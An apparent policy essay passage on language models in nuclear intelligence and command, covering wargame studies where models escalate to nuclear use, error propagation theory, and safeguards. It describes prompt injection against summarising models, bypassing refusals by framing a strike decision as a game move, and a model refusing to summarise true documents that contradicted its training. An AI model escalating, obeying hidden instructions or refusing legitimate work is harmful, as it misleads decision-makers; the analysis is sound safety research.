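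Both figures can be right, but the label on the second is slightly too strong. Two of the actions above 450 are only threats: a demand for surrender with missiles aimed at major cities, and a final warning before an all-out attack. Payne mentions three occasions on which a state made a strategic threat without the consequences of nuclear war. If those were three separate games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, the share with actual use would be 17 of 21, or 81 per cent. It is safe to say that in 20 of 21 games, at least one model used a nuclear weapon or made a strategic nuclear threat.

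The models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower action, and a rule simulating accidents raised it to the maximum. In such cases the opponent saw only the attack and could not know it was an accident.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look much safer. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference.

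One of those storylines starts by telling each leader that intelligence agencies have "high confidence" that the other side is in the final stages of preparing a nuclear attack. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. When Claude faced Gemini in the same scenario, it pointed out a line elsewhere in its briefing that gave confidence in the intelligence as only "moderate with significant gaps", and it began by returning its forces to their original positions. A single game can't show what Claude would have done without that line, but a one-paragraph summary of the briefing could easily have left it out while keeping the warning.

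### Whether the games invite escalation

Payne's game rewarded force, because the side that took the more forceful action each turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won. The storylines also pushed the models towards action, with warnings that allies would defect if the models backed down or that hesitation meant annihilation. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, but a concession could hardly have helped it win. The 95 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often these models would recommend nuclear use to a real government.

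Payne's best defence is that the same rules led to very different behaviour. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated within a few turns, while GPT-5.2 playing itself never went beyond signalling. Differences between models are therefore more informative than the totals, although 21 games are too few to measure them precisely. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios to people for comparison, but Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than their models were.

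*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) supports the objection with direct evidence that a game can change a model's response. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. This also suggests that refusals offer little protection in a headquarters, where officers routinely play wargames and could phrase the question as part of a game without intending to bypass a refusal.

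The objection is weaker against the benchmark. Four of its five options escalate the crisis, but two of the five are nuclear, so random answers would have been nuclear 40 per cent of the time, well above the rate for any model. Jensen and colleagues also repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Of the 40 alternatives they proposed across all subjects, 28 were judged by at least one of two reviewers to match the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful, so the fixed list probably makes the models look slightly more aggressive than they are. The list can't explain all of their inconsistency, since the older models that Shrivastava and colleagues tested were inconsistent even without one.

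For intelligence work, the most important missing option is a request for more information, like the late check that stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. A model that picks a nuclear threat from a list of five options might first ask whether the launchers had really moved, if it were allowed to. None of these studies put a false claim in the briefing to test whether the model would question it before giving advice.

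## Theories of how an error spreads or is stopped

Researchers have measured single steps, such as how often a model misreports its sources and how often readers notice, but no experiment has followed a false claim from an AI summary to a nuclear decision. Work on how the steps combine is still theoretical and draws on probability, sociologists' accounts of accidents, and arguments about what leaders would do with the time AI saves.

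### Errors that start outside nuclear command

In Shanahan's view, AI would affect nuclear decisions even if every government kept it out of every system it calls nuclear. Staff in a conventional headquarters might use a language model to define a problem or analyse a mission. Their conclusions would go into a broader assessment that nuclear planners would read, perhaps with no sign that AI had contributed. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary networks exchange data with them or could.

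One of Shanahan's main worries is that several AI systems will use one another's output. For example, a translation program might render "be ready to leave" as "leave". A second program would summarise the intercept as a departure, and a third would move the brigade to the top of a list of threats. A fourth might point a satellite at the roads instead of the garrison, where the launchers are still parked. The last three programs would all have worked as designed, but the fourth would have made the first one's mistake harder to find.

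Shanahan explains well how an error could spread but offers little evidence of how often this would happen. He describes no actual case, and he concedes that some of the effects may differ little from those before AI. Even then, a rumour in an embassy cable could reach a president. The 2026 report on the Chinese ship fits part of his account, since its readers apparently didn't know about the chatbot, but it led to a planned boarding, not a nuclear decision. Shanahan also judged the language models of September 2025 too unreliable for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved since then, but even if errors are now rarer, one could still spread in the same way.

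Shanahan thinks no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, which makes his claim hard to test. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) reports a similar gap for non-nuclear command systems. Researchers have studied individual trends, such as machine learning and disinformation, but understand too little about their combined effect on the risk of war.

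### Why Perrow and Sagan expect accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such combined effects after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain the two properties it depends on. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly changes others, leaving people little time to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design.

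Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Sagan, a political scientist, applied the theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Using formerly classified archives, he found close calls that the public had not known about. *Limits of safety*, his abstract for a talk on this research, gives three reasons to expect more. Backup devices often share hidden weaknesses, one failure in a tightly coupled system quickly causes others, and organisations learn less than they should from near misses because people protect their own interests. An office whose reputation depends on an AI tool, for instance, has little reason to count the tool's mistakes.

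The intelligence chain is complex. A single intercept can enter a dozen reports whose writers have never met. How tightly the chain is coupled depends on how quickly people act on those reports. In a quiet month, an analyst can hold a report, ask a linguist about a word, and send a correction that arrives before anyone acts. In a crisis, people act sooner, so the correction is more likely to come too late. Software that updates every commander's screen as soon as a summary exists would tighten the coupling further. By Perrow's reasoning, the same tool could be fairly safe in a quiet month and dangerous in a crisis.

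Dulac and colleagues think that both Perrow and his critics focus too much on broken parts. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its legs produced a stray signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as a landing, so it shut down the engines. The legs and the software each worked as specified, so testing each part separately would not reveal such a fault. The strike on the school in Minab may have had a similar cause.

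They also consider Perrow too pessimistic. He treated backup as the main way to make a system safer, but engineers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. An agency could loosen the coupling by requiring a person to approve a report before it reaches other systems.

### The high-reliability reply

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with few disasters. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examined aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a moving deck, and questioned the view that such organisations must eventually fail spectacularly. Later researchers looked for the habits behind good safety records and found constant training, close study of near misses, leaders who valued safety as highly as performance, and several people sharing responsibility for each critical task. On a carrier, at least three people control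 the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

That last rule works because calling off a landing is nearly always safe, since the pilot can fly around and try again. Dulac and colleagues point out that the sailor has authority only to call off a landing. Stopping a report about nuclear warheads is riskier for a junior analyst. It may prevent a disaster if the report is false, but if the report is true, the delay could deprive the government of the warning it needed.

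Dulac and colleagues also object that the successful organisations were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so they can correct a mistake before two planes collide. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers observed them in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flights in bad weather. This evidence supports the value of spare time and distance, but it is a weak guide to how an organisation performs without either, as a nuclear command would have to in the last minutes before a missile arrived.

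Sagan's verdict lies between the two schools. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the military controlled American nuclear forces "with less success than we knew" but with more than anyone should reasonably have expected. Both schools agree that organisations should learn from near misses, although Sagan doubts that they will. The schools disagree most sharply about backup, and simple arithmetic can show when a second report or a second reader helps.

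### One report that looks like two

The first calculation illustrates circular reporting with invented numbers. Suppose that on any day of a tense month there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a missile brigade has collected nuclear warheads from storage. If it has, an intelligence channel reports this 95 per cent of the time. If it hasn't, the channel still reports it 1 per cent of the time, because of a mistranslation, a hoax or a language model hallucination.

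Over 100,000 such days, the brigade would collect warheads on 100 days and leave them in storage on 99,900. The channel would produce 95 true reports and 999 false ones, so the chance that any one report is true is

95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

Real events are so rare that most reports are false, even when the rate of false reports is small. A report therefore has only about a 9 per cent chance of being true, much lower than many people would expect from a channel that catches 95 per cent of real events. But the chance was 0.1 per cent before the report, so an officer who receives one should look for more evidence.

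Suppose a second, independent channel with the same error rates reports the same thing. It would confirm 95 per cent of the 95 true reports, or about 90, and 1 per cent of the 999 false ones, or about 10. The chance that the brigade has the warheads is now 90 ÷ (90 + 10), or 90 per cent.

If the second report only rewords the first, it is just as likely to follow a false report as a true one, so it adds no information and the chance stays at 9 per cent. An officer who mistook it for independent confirmation would overestimate the chance tenfold.

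Real channels often fall between these cases. Suppose the second channel repeats the first one time in ten and otherwise works independently. It would confirm about 91 of the true reports and 109 of the false ones, so the chance that a confirmed report is true would fall to about 45 per cent. An officer who can't tell which confirmations are repeats loses half the value of the confirmation, even though the second channel works independently 90 per cent of the time.

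| What the officer has received | Chance that the brigade has the warheads |
|---|---|
| No report yet | 0.1% |
| One report | 9% |
| Two reports from independent channels | 90% |
| Two, from channels where the second repeats the first one time in ten | 45% |
| Two, from channels where the second repeats the first half the time | 16% |
| One report and a repackaged copy | 9% |

Language models could make it harder to recognise that two reports come from the same intercept. Such reports often used to share an odd phrase or a misspelt name, which an attentive analyst might notice, but a model can easily remove these traces when it rewrites the text. Models could also create a loop inside a single agency. If someone files an AI summary in the document store, another model may later retrieve it and cite it as a source alongside the original intercept.

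A false report can cause the event it describes. If the United States disperses bombers because it believes the brigade has warheads, Russia may respond by issuing warheads to it. The next satellite image would then be accurate and independent of the first report, and it would seem to prove that report right.

Omitting evidence can distort the estimate as badly as counting it twice. Suppose a satellite image shows the storage site undisturbed, and such an image appears 95 per cent of the time when the warheads are still there and 5 per cent when they have gone. Together with one report from the first channel, the image lowers the chance that the warheads have gone to about 0.5 per cent. If a summary includes the report but omits the image, its reader would estimate that chance at 9 per cent.

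The starting chance, or base rate, matters just as much. If it were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, a single unconfirmed report would raise it to 91 per cent. A president might well start from 1 in 10 after two weeks of alarming briefings, even if those briefings rested on an earlier error. There have been too few nuclear crises to establish the right number. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) notes that AI also has little crisis data to learn from.

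### Two checks with the same weakness

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that engineers have long multiplied small chances of failure to show that an aircraft is far safer than any test could establish. As with missile-warning sensors, the method works only if the parts fail independently. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet over the Indian Ocean. The industry had considered the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when it received a number too large for it to handle. An identical backup had just received the same number and shut down too.

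Human checks on a summary can all miss the same error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an armed force produces 100,000 AI summaries a year and 100 of them contain a serious false claim. A first reader catches 90 per cent of these errors, leaving ten. A second reader, who checks the summaries against the original intercepts and images, catches 90 per cent of the rest, leaving one.

Now suppose that the second reader only compares a slide with the AI summary a colleague based it on. The false claim is in both, so the slide looks right. This reader catches only 20 per cent of the remaining errors, and eight survive instead of one, even though the procedure still involves two people and two signatures. A third reader of the same kind would hardly help, since six or seven errors would still get through.

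Checking a summary with a second company's model should work better than asking the first model again, but perhaps not by much. Downer cites experiments in which backup systems with different designs failed together less often than identical ones, though more often than fully independent ones would have. He describes a stronger method, in which the two systems use different inputs. Navy navigators, for example, compare a satellite position with bearings they take on landmarks, which a fault in the satellite signal doesn't affect. For a summary about warheads, the equivalent is to look at a picture of the storage site.

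Extra checks can also change how people behave. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan discussed plans to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He warned that new guards might share a weakness with the old ones, that each guard might leave the work to the others, or that managers might feel so well protected that they took more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's argument shows only that managers should think carefully about how many guards to post, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

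Bunn seems to be right about moderate laziness in the example of the invented summaries. If two independent readers each relaxed a little because the other was there, and caught 80 per cent of the errors instead of 90, four errors would get through, compared with ten for one careful reader. Two readers would do worse than one only if each caught less than about 68 per cent. Overconfidence is harder to dismiss. If the armed force produced ten times as many summaries because it had two checks, ten serious errors would get through even with excellent readers.

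The calculation is a small event tree, an engineering method that follows a fault through each safeguard and multiplies the chances. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that governments borrow such methods from the regulation of nuclear power stations to judge AI in nuclear command. Officials would at least have to write down how often they expect each check to work. But Downer doubts that any such tree can include every way parts affect one another, and officials might overlook a number like the 20 per cent in the example.

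### The case that AI lowers the risk

Much of the argument so far would apply to any bad source, and AI may be the best available remedy for some of them. A model can compare a new intercept with 3,000 earlier ones in minutes and list every document that contradicts it, which a tired analyst can't do. It also doesn't get bored, whereas people, as Downer notes, are poor at watching a stable system for a very rare fault. A model has no career reason to please superiors, although training can make it too agreeable.

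Fewer false reports would also make true reports more useful. In the first calculation, if AI helped the channel cut its rate of false reports from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a single report would be right about 49 per cent of the time instead of 9 per cent. Officers would face about a tenth as many false alarms and have less reason to ignore the next report.

Several people with experience in government or nuclear policy expect benefits of this kind. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI will be "hugely beneficial" to early warning and has to run throughout the nuclear command system, as long as the president makes the decision to launch. Scharre and Depp argued in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could reduce nuclear risk through better warning if governments implemented it properly. AI could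 also make a country's forces more likely to survive a first strike, which would reduce the pressure on its leaders to launch quickly.

Others see AI as a way to broaden leaders' thinking. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes running a language model through hundreds of versions of a war between the United States and China. Nuclear use tended to appear when one side was about to lose the battle for a region, not when its survival was at stake, and it rarely brought a clear victory. Keay concludes that refusing such tools would also be risky, because leaders would have to rely on a handful of historical crises and small wargames. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, likewise wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how wars escalate. Simulated crises have their own biases, but a staff that had examined many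 of them might be less easily convinced by one alarming summary.

Too little trust can also be dangerous. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and to judge it accurately only with experience. He compares the second stage to the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better ones already available. A commander who distrusted a model might dismiss its correct warning that an alarm was false. Shanahan agrees that a bias against machines could be "equally calamitous".

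Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that many of the frightening scenarios require armed forces to act against their own interests, because they want reliable weapons, test them, and dislike giving up control. This argument is convincing for launch authority but less so for office chatbots, which nobody treats as weapons and which the Pentagon's 30-day rule leaves little time to test.

The benefits also depend on the task. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, considers AI less risky where people have time to review its output, can compare it with a known truth, and can carry on without it if it fails. A list of contradictions between documents meets all three conditions fairly well. An officer can open the two documents and see whether they disagree, and a mistaken entry wastes only a few minutes. A judgement about what an adversary intends is hard to compare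 with a known truth, and Lin considers such tasks inherently risky for AI. Much of the argument for AI's benefits concerns radar and satellite data, which later observations can often confirm or refute, so it doesn't automatically apply to a summary of Russian plans.

Even with sensors, an AI's ability to catch an error depends largely on which data it receives. Lin argues that an AI combining warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the exercise tape of November 1979 for a real attack, because the tape contained everything a real attack would produce. That is probably true of an AI that received only the same feed as the displays, but software with its own connection to the radars and satellites might have exposed the error in seconds.

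### When faster work leaves more time

Messmer and Horowitz both argue that AI could give leaders more time to think by recognising a launch sooner. Their reasoning is sound when something outside anyone's control, such as a missile's flight time, sets the deadline. If software cut four minutes from the officers' assessment, the president could have four more minutes.

In a slower crisis, people set most of the deadlines themselves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false report arrives and a satellite image 12 hours later would disprove it. Staff take six hours to prepare a briefing and leaders discuss it for eight, so the leaders decide after 14 hours and see the image in time. If AI cuts the staff work to one hour and the leaders keep the same deadline, they gain five hours of discussion and still see the image. But if they discuss the briefing for the usual eight hours and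 then act, they decide after nine hours, three hours before the image arrives.

AI can speed up the briefing, but it can't make a satellite pass overhead or a foreign minister return a call any sooner. Faster staff work therefore lengthens deliberation only if leaders choose to use the saved hours to wait, ask questions or talk to the other side. Waiting is also risky, because if the report is true, five extra hours may give the adversary time to finish its preparations.

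Competition will tempt leaders to act sooner. According to Horowitz, armed forces want AI so that they can decide before an opponent does. If both sides speed up, neither gains any time to think, and each may fear losing a conventional war before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. A government in that position might plan to launch on warning, or give commanders advance authority to launch. People in a hurry also rely more on intuition, which makes them less likely to question a fluent summary.

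The public record doesn't show which use of the time is more likely. General Cotton's wish to give a president options much sooner is compatible with both. A president could spend the saved time thinking, or could expect an answer within minutes from then on. The Pentagon could also use AI to do the same work with fewer staff, as the Army did in exercises with a much smaller targeting cell, which would leave leaders with no more time than before and fewer people to ask.

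### Comparing AI with people who work alone

No intelligence system is free of error, so a fair comparison is between a model and analysts who have no AI. Suppose these analysts make twice as many serious false claims as the model. The table extends the second calculation, which uses invented numbers, to both the analysts and the model.

| Who writes the 100,000 summaries | Serious false claims | Left after the first check | Left if the second reader uses the originals | Left if the second reader uses the same text |
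|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 100 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Analysts without AI | 200 | 20 | 2 | 16 |

If the second reader works the same way in both cases, half as many errors survive with the model. But if analysts used to check the originals and the new system encourages them to check only the AI's text, surviving errors rise from two to eight, even though the model is twice as accurate as the people it replaced. In a case like the Gulf of Tonkin, however, an AI tool that led officials to the original intercepts could help even if it made mistakes of its own.

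In these examples, the independence of the checks matters more than the accuracy of the writer. Doubling the writer's accuracy halves the surviving errors, while losing an independent second reader multiplies them by eight. The exact ratio depends on the invented numbers. Critics and supporters of AI could both accept the reasoning and still disagree about what happens in a real headquarters, where critics expect the summary to replace the originals and supporters expect AI to make the originals easier to search.

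Supporters and critics also start from different base rates. People who think real nuclear preparations are extremely rare will worry most about false reports, while those who think an adversary may well be preparing an attack will worry more that a slow, sceptical staff will fail to deliver a warning. Supporters also assume that leaders will spend the time saved thinking, while critics assume that competition will use it up.

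Horowitz writes that people who believe luck prevented an accidental nuclear war during the Cold War tend to see any new complexity as dangerous, while those who credit skill and training expect armed forces to manage AI too. But if people and older computers avoided such a war mainly through luck, they set a poor standard, and a tool that caught even some of their errors could be worth having despite the new ones it introduced.

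## Safeguards and how far they have been tested

A safeguard against one fault may do nothing about another. Software that catches an invented forest site in a summary will not detect that a Russian officer staged a radio message. Researchers have tested most of the technical defences, though rarely on anything like secret intelligence, and have hardly tested the office procedures. Most laws and diplomatic pledges are about who decides to launch.

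### Links from each claim to its source

One simple defence is to make the model cite a source passage for every sentence it writes. In a stricter version, the model has to quote the passage, and ordinary software checks that those exact words appear in the document, so an invented quotation fails the check. If a summary wrongly said that fuel trucks had reached the missile brigade, an officer could see from the quotation beside it that they had gone to a neighbouring regiment.

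The best support for linking AI summaries to their sources comes from an experiment with wildlife articles, in which readers who saw source passages caught about twice as many wrong answers as readers who saw an AI explanation. But a link can lead to a real passage that doesn't support the claim, and European broadcasters found that AI answers about the news often had serious sourcing faults. If an adversary planted the source document, the link may make a false claim look better supported.

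Links from a summary to its sources also don't show what the summary left out. An agency could have the software list every document the model received and mark those that no sentence cites. The satellite report on the parked launchers would then be marked as uncited. Producing the list would take almost no extra time, but in a real crisis it might contain hundreds of uncited documents, and someone would have to rank them.

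### A second model as checker

A second model can compare a summary with its source documents and label each claim as supported, unsupported or contradicted. This takes seconds and can catch invented details, wrong connections and dropped qualifiers. In the study of disaster reports, the models' labels matched a human reviewer's often enough to be useful, but not often enough to replace the reviewer.

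The bigger problem with using one model to check another is that models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Wrong answers picked at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when different companies had built them. A hidden instruction on a hostile web page could also mislead both models if both read the page.

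The check would be more independent if the second model were not given the first summary. An agency could ask both models the same fixed questions, such as whether the brigade has left and which report is the most recent, and alert an analyst when the answers differ. A difference would be a good reason to open the original reports, but agreement would prove much less because both models might have misread the same ambiguous word.

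### Separating documents from instructions

Developers try to stop prompt injection by marking off outside text, training models to ignore instructions in it, and filtering out suspicious passages. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. An intelligence service would also adapt its attacks if it could find out which defence it faced.

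A stronger approach restricts the model that reads outside text. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. Another model reads the documents but can't change the plan or use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks which data came from outside. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of a standard set of office tasks with guaranteed protection against hijacked actions, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system.

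The guarantee is worth that small drawback, but it doesn't cover summaries. Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that only make a model misreport the text it reads, which are the most important kind for intelligence summaries. A web page could still get the reading model to call a missile movement "routine", because this requires no forbidden action.

An agency can still limit the damage from hidden instructions. If the model summarises each document separately, an instruction on a web page can't make it omit a satellite report. If software turns web pages into images and reads the text from the images, most invisible text is lost. The first measure makes it harder for the model to connect information across documents, and neither helps against a planted article that contains no instructions.

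### Models that decline to answer

When intelligence reports don't give a brigade's destination, a summary that marks it as unknown is more useful than one that contains a guess. Developers can encourage models to acknowledge such gaps by taking points off for wrong answers in training and testing. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. If it declined to answer the 100 it was least sure of, and these included 40 of the wrong ones, only ten errors would remain. Analysts would have to answer those 100 questions themselves, including 60 that the model would have got right.

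This only works if the model can recognise the questions it should decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no known answer, lacked essential details or rested on a false premise. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24 per cent worse at declining, on average. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that reasons better will be more likely to decline questions it can't answer.

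Refusals can also do harm in a crisis. A model might decline to summarise a true report because it looks like misinformation, as Claude did with many documents that contradicted its training. An impatient officer might then rephrase the question until the model answered. A partial refusal would be safer. The model would report what the documents support and mark the one point they leave open.

### Telling readers that AI was involved

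The first readers of the false report on the Chinese ship apparently did not know that a chatbot had helped to write it. Shanahan wants US leaders to require, at a minimum, explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. Readers who know that AI was used can ask whether anyone checked the text.

For about 19 months the United States had a rule of this kind, in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. The framework barred agencies from distributing analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without a clear warning. If AI was the sole means of producing finished intelligence, the agency also had to test it in realistic conditions, arrange an independent evaluation where practicable, and train its operators.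 The word "solely" left a large gap. In the case of the ship report, an analyst chose the question and sent out the result, so the agency could have argued that the rule didn't apply.

No published experiment shows that labeling a report as AI-assisted helps intelligence officers catch more errors. The label might also lead them to dismiss a correct warning, and once AI is used in nearly every report, readers will learn very little from it. It would be more useful to mark the sentences a model wrote and record whether a person had compared them with the source material. Writers could add these marks in seconds, but the marks would have to stay with the sentences when someone copied them onto a slide.

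### Checking before forces act

Checking the original material seems to be the only safeguard publicly known to have stopped a false AI report before forces acted on it. It catches mistranslations, fabrications, omitted doubts and circular reporting, because an officer sees what the first source said. It doesn't catch a staged message, and it fails if the officer lacks the clearance, language or technical knowledge to understand the original.

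The time needed for verification depends on how much the officer checks. Suppose a briefing makes 12 factual claims and each takes four minutes to check, about as long as clinicians in simulations took to edit one AI draft. One officer would need 48 minutes to check them all, and four officers dividing the work would need 12, which is more than a president might have after a missile warning. But if only two of the claims would change the decision, one officer could check those in eight minutes.

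A crisis that lasts for days leaves time for even the full check, but in the last minutes before a missile arrives, leaders have to rely mostly on earlier checks. An agency should therefore check a report about Russian launchers when it first goes out, before two weeks of further reports build on it.

A stricter rule, adapted from the two-sensor rule in missile warning, would require an independent channel to confirm any claim that a nuclear-armed state was preparing its weapons. The second channel would need a different original source as well as a different office. In the earlier invented example of a brigade collecting warheads, requiring two independent channels to agree would cut the false reports from 999 to about ten, but it would also raise the number of real cases missed from five to about ten out of 100.

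Those extra misses are a good reason to require confirmation before leaders act, but not before they are warned. An agency could send leaders the first report at once, marked as unconfirmed, and the leaders could wait for the second channel to confirm it before moving forces. The rule would still fail if an adversary staged evidence in both channels, or if only one source could observe the brigade. No public rule requires such confirmation for written intelligence.

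### Tests with tired people and hostile documents

Most experiments test either a model or the people who read its output. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a memo by a policy fellow, proposes testing them together. Officials would first measure how often a model invents information when given data like what it would handle in use, which might be classified. They would then test it with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Finally, red teams, which play the adversary, would attack the system and observe how both the model and the operators behave.

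This would fill the largest gap in the research, since nobody has published such a test on intelligence officers. Under the memo, several defence and nuclear offices would write the framework, and the Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command would apply it. The memo would also bring AI specialists into the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates American warhead and delivery programmes. It is still a proposal and covers only NC3 and warhead maintenance. The framework would not have applied to the ship report, which came from a special operations headquarters.

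About 30 officials and experts at a February 2025 workshop knew of no US guidance or metrics for judging AI in NC3, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). There was also no agreed way to compare AI with other means of giving a president more time, such as a change in doctrine. Participants thought language models might suit intelligence work and wargames close to NC3, but that the risks there were poorly understood.

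Other proposals cover more of intelligence work. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former AI chief of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues for approving models for specific uses instead of declaring them safe for government in general. A model might then be approved for translation but not for judging an adversary's intent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls on every nuclear-armed state to hold regular independent reviews of its nuclear and related systems. The reviews would have to consider AI in intelligence analysis as well as in command.

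Red teams can miss faults they don't test for. In the public competition on prompt injection, most attacks counted only if the model took a particular action. A red team using the same scoring could pass a model that quietly left a satellite report out of its summary. Shanahan considers exercises and wargames crucial, but not sufficient on their own.

### The argument against moving slowly

This testing takes time, and the Trump administration thinks the United States has already lost too much. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump blamed earlier bureaucracy for slowing AI adoption while competitors developed their own military and intelligence systems. He wants to close the gap between the models the public can use and those available to national security staff. This fits Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is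 riskier than imperfect alignment.

The argument is persuasive for summaries. Newer models resist prompt injection much better than those of a year ago, so a two-year approval process could leave analysts with a tool that is easier to manipulate. If the official tool is poor, some analysts will be tempted to paste sensitive text into a better, unapproved one. Without AI, an overworked analyst may never read the one intercept that shows a real attack is coming.

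However, the military could adopt new models quickly and still require an officer to open the original intelligence before forces move. Much of the testing could also be quick. An agency could prepare several hundred old cases in advance, with known errors and planted instructions, and run every new model through them in a day or so. Tests with tired officers would take longer, but some would fit within the Pentagon's 30-day target.

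In the June memorandum, Trump gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, and asked for plans for a test range. No results appear to be public. The Arms Control Association's Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and another June order as a turn towards caution. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* criticises the memorandum for giving agencies little guidance on how to protect people's rights. Both readings are fair, since the memorandum demands reliable systems but leaves most of the detail to later documents.

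### Pledges and laws

In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan warned that the most consequential risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe rather than AI with authority over weapons. Few of the official commitments address that risk.

| Measure | Main subject | Does it cover the information leaders receive? | Status in late 2026 |
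|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and French paper, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Yes, in principle | Political pledge; does not mention AI |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Responsible military use of AI | Only in general terms | Non-binding; does not mention nuclear weapons |
| Framework under Memorandum 25, 2024 | Banned and high-impact uses of AI | Yes | Revoked |
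| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Political statement |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Carrying out the president's decision | Not in its rule on human action | Statement of policy in law |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | Partly | Non-binding |
| June 2026 memorandum | Faster adoption and testing of AI | In general terms | In force; public text does not mention nuclear weapons |
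| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Serious AI incidents | Undecided | Being set up |

The 2022 paper has the most useful wording. In it, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Read literally, "informing" includes the intelligence summary that reaches the president. But the paper does not define "critical", and an officer who glanced at a chatbot's summary before forwarding it could count as human involvement.

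A draft of the Political Declaration, an American initiative on military AI, contained similar language. Shanahan points out that the final text omits this language and any mention of nuclear weapons. The wider group of countries that endorsed the declaration therefore made no promise about what informs a nuclear decision. Mishra and Reiner (2025) show in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that US Strategic Command kept the wording in its 2025 statement to Congress. The command also said there that AI would speed up human decisions, so supplying AI summaries faster could be consistent with both parts of the statement.

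Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who launched because of a false summary would still comply with it. The launch would also comply with the passage in American law that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, which protects the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision. The UN resolution covers slightly more because command systems include warning systems, but it would not clearly cover a chatbot in an ordinary intelligence office.

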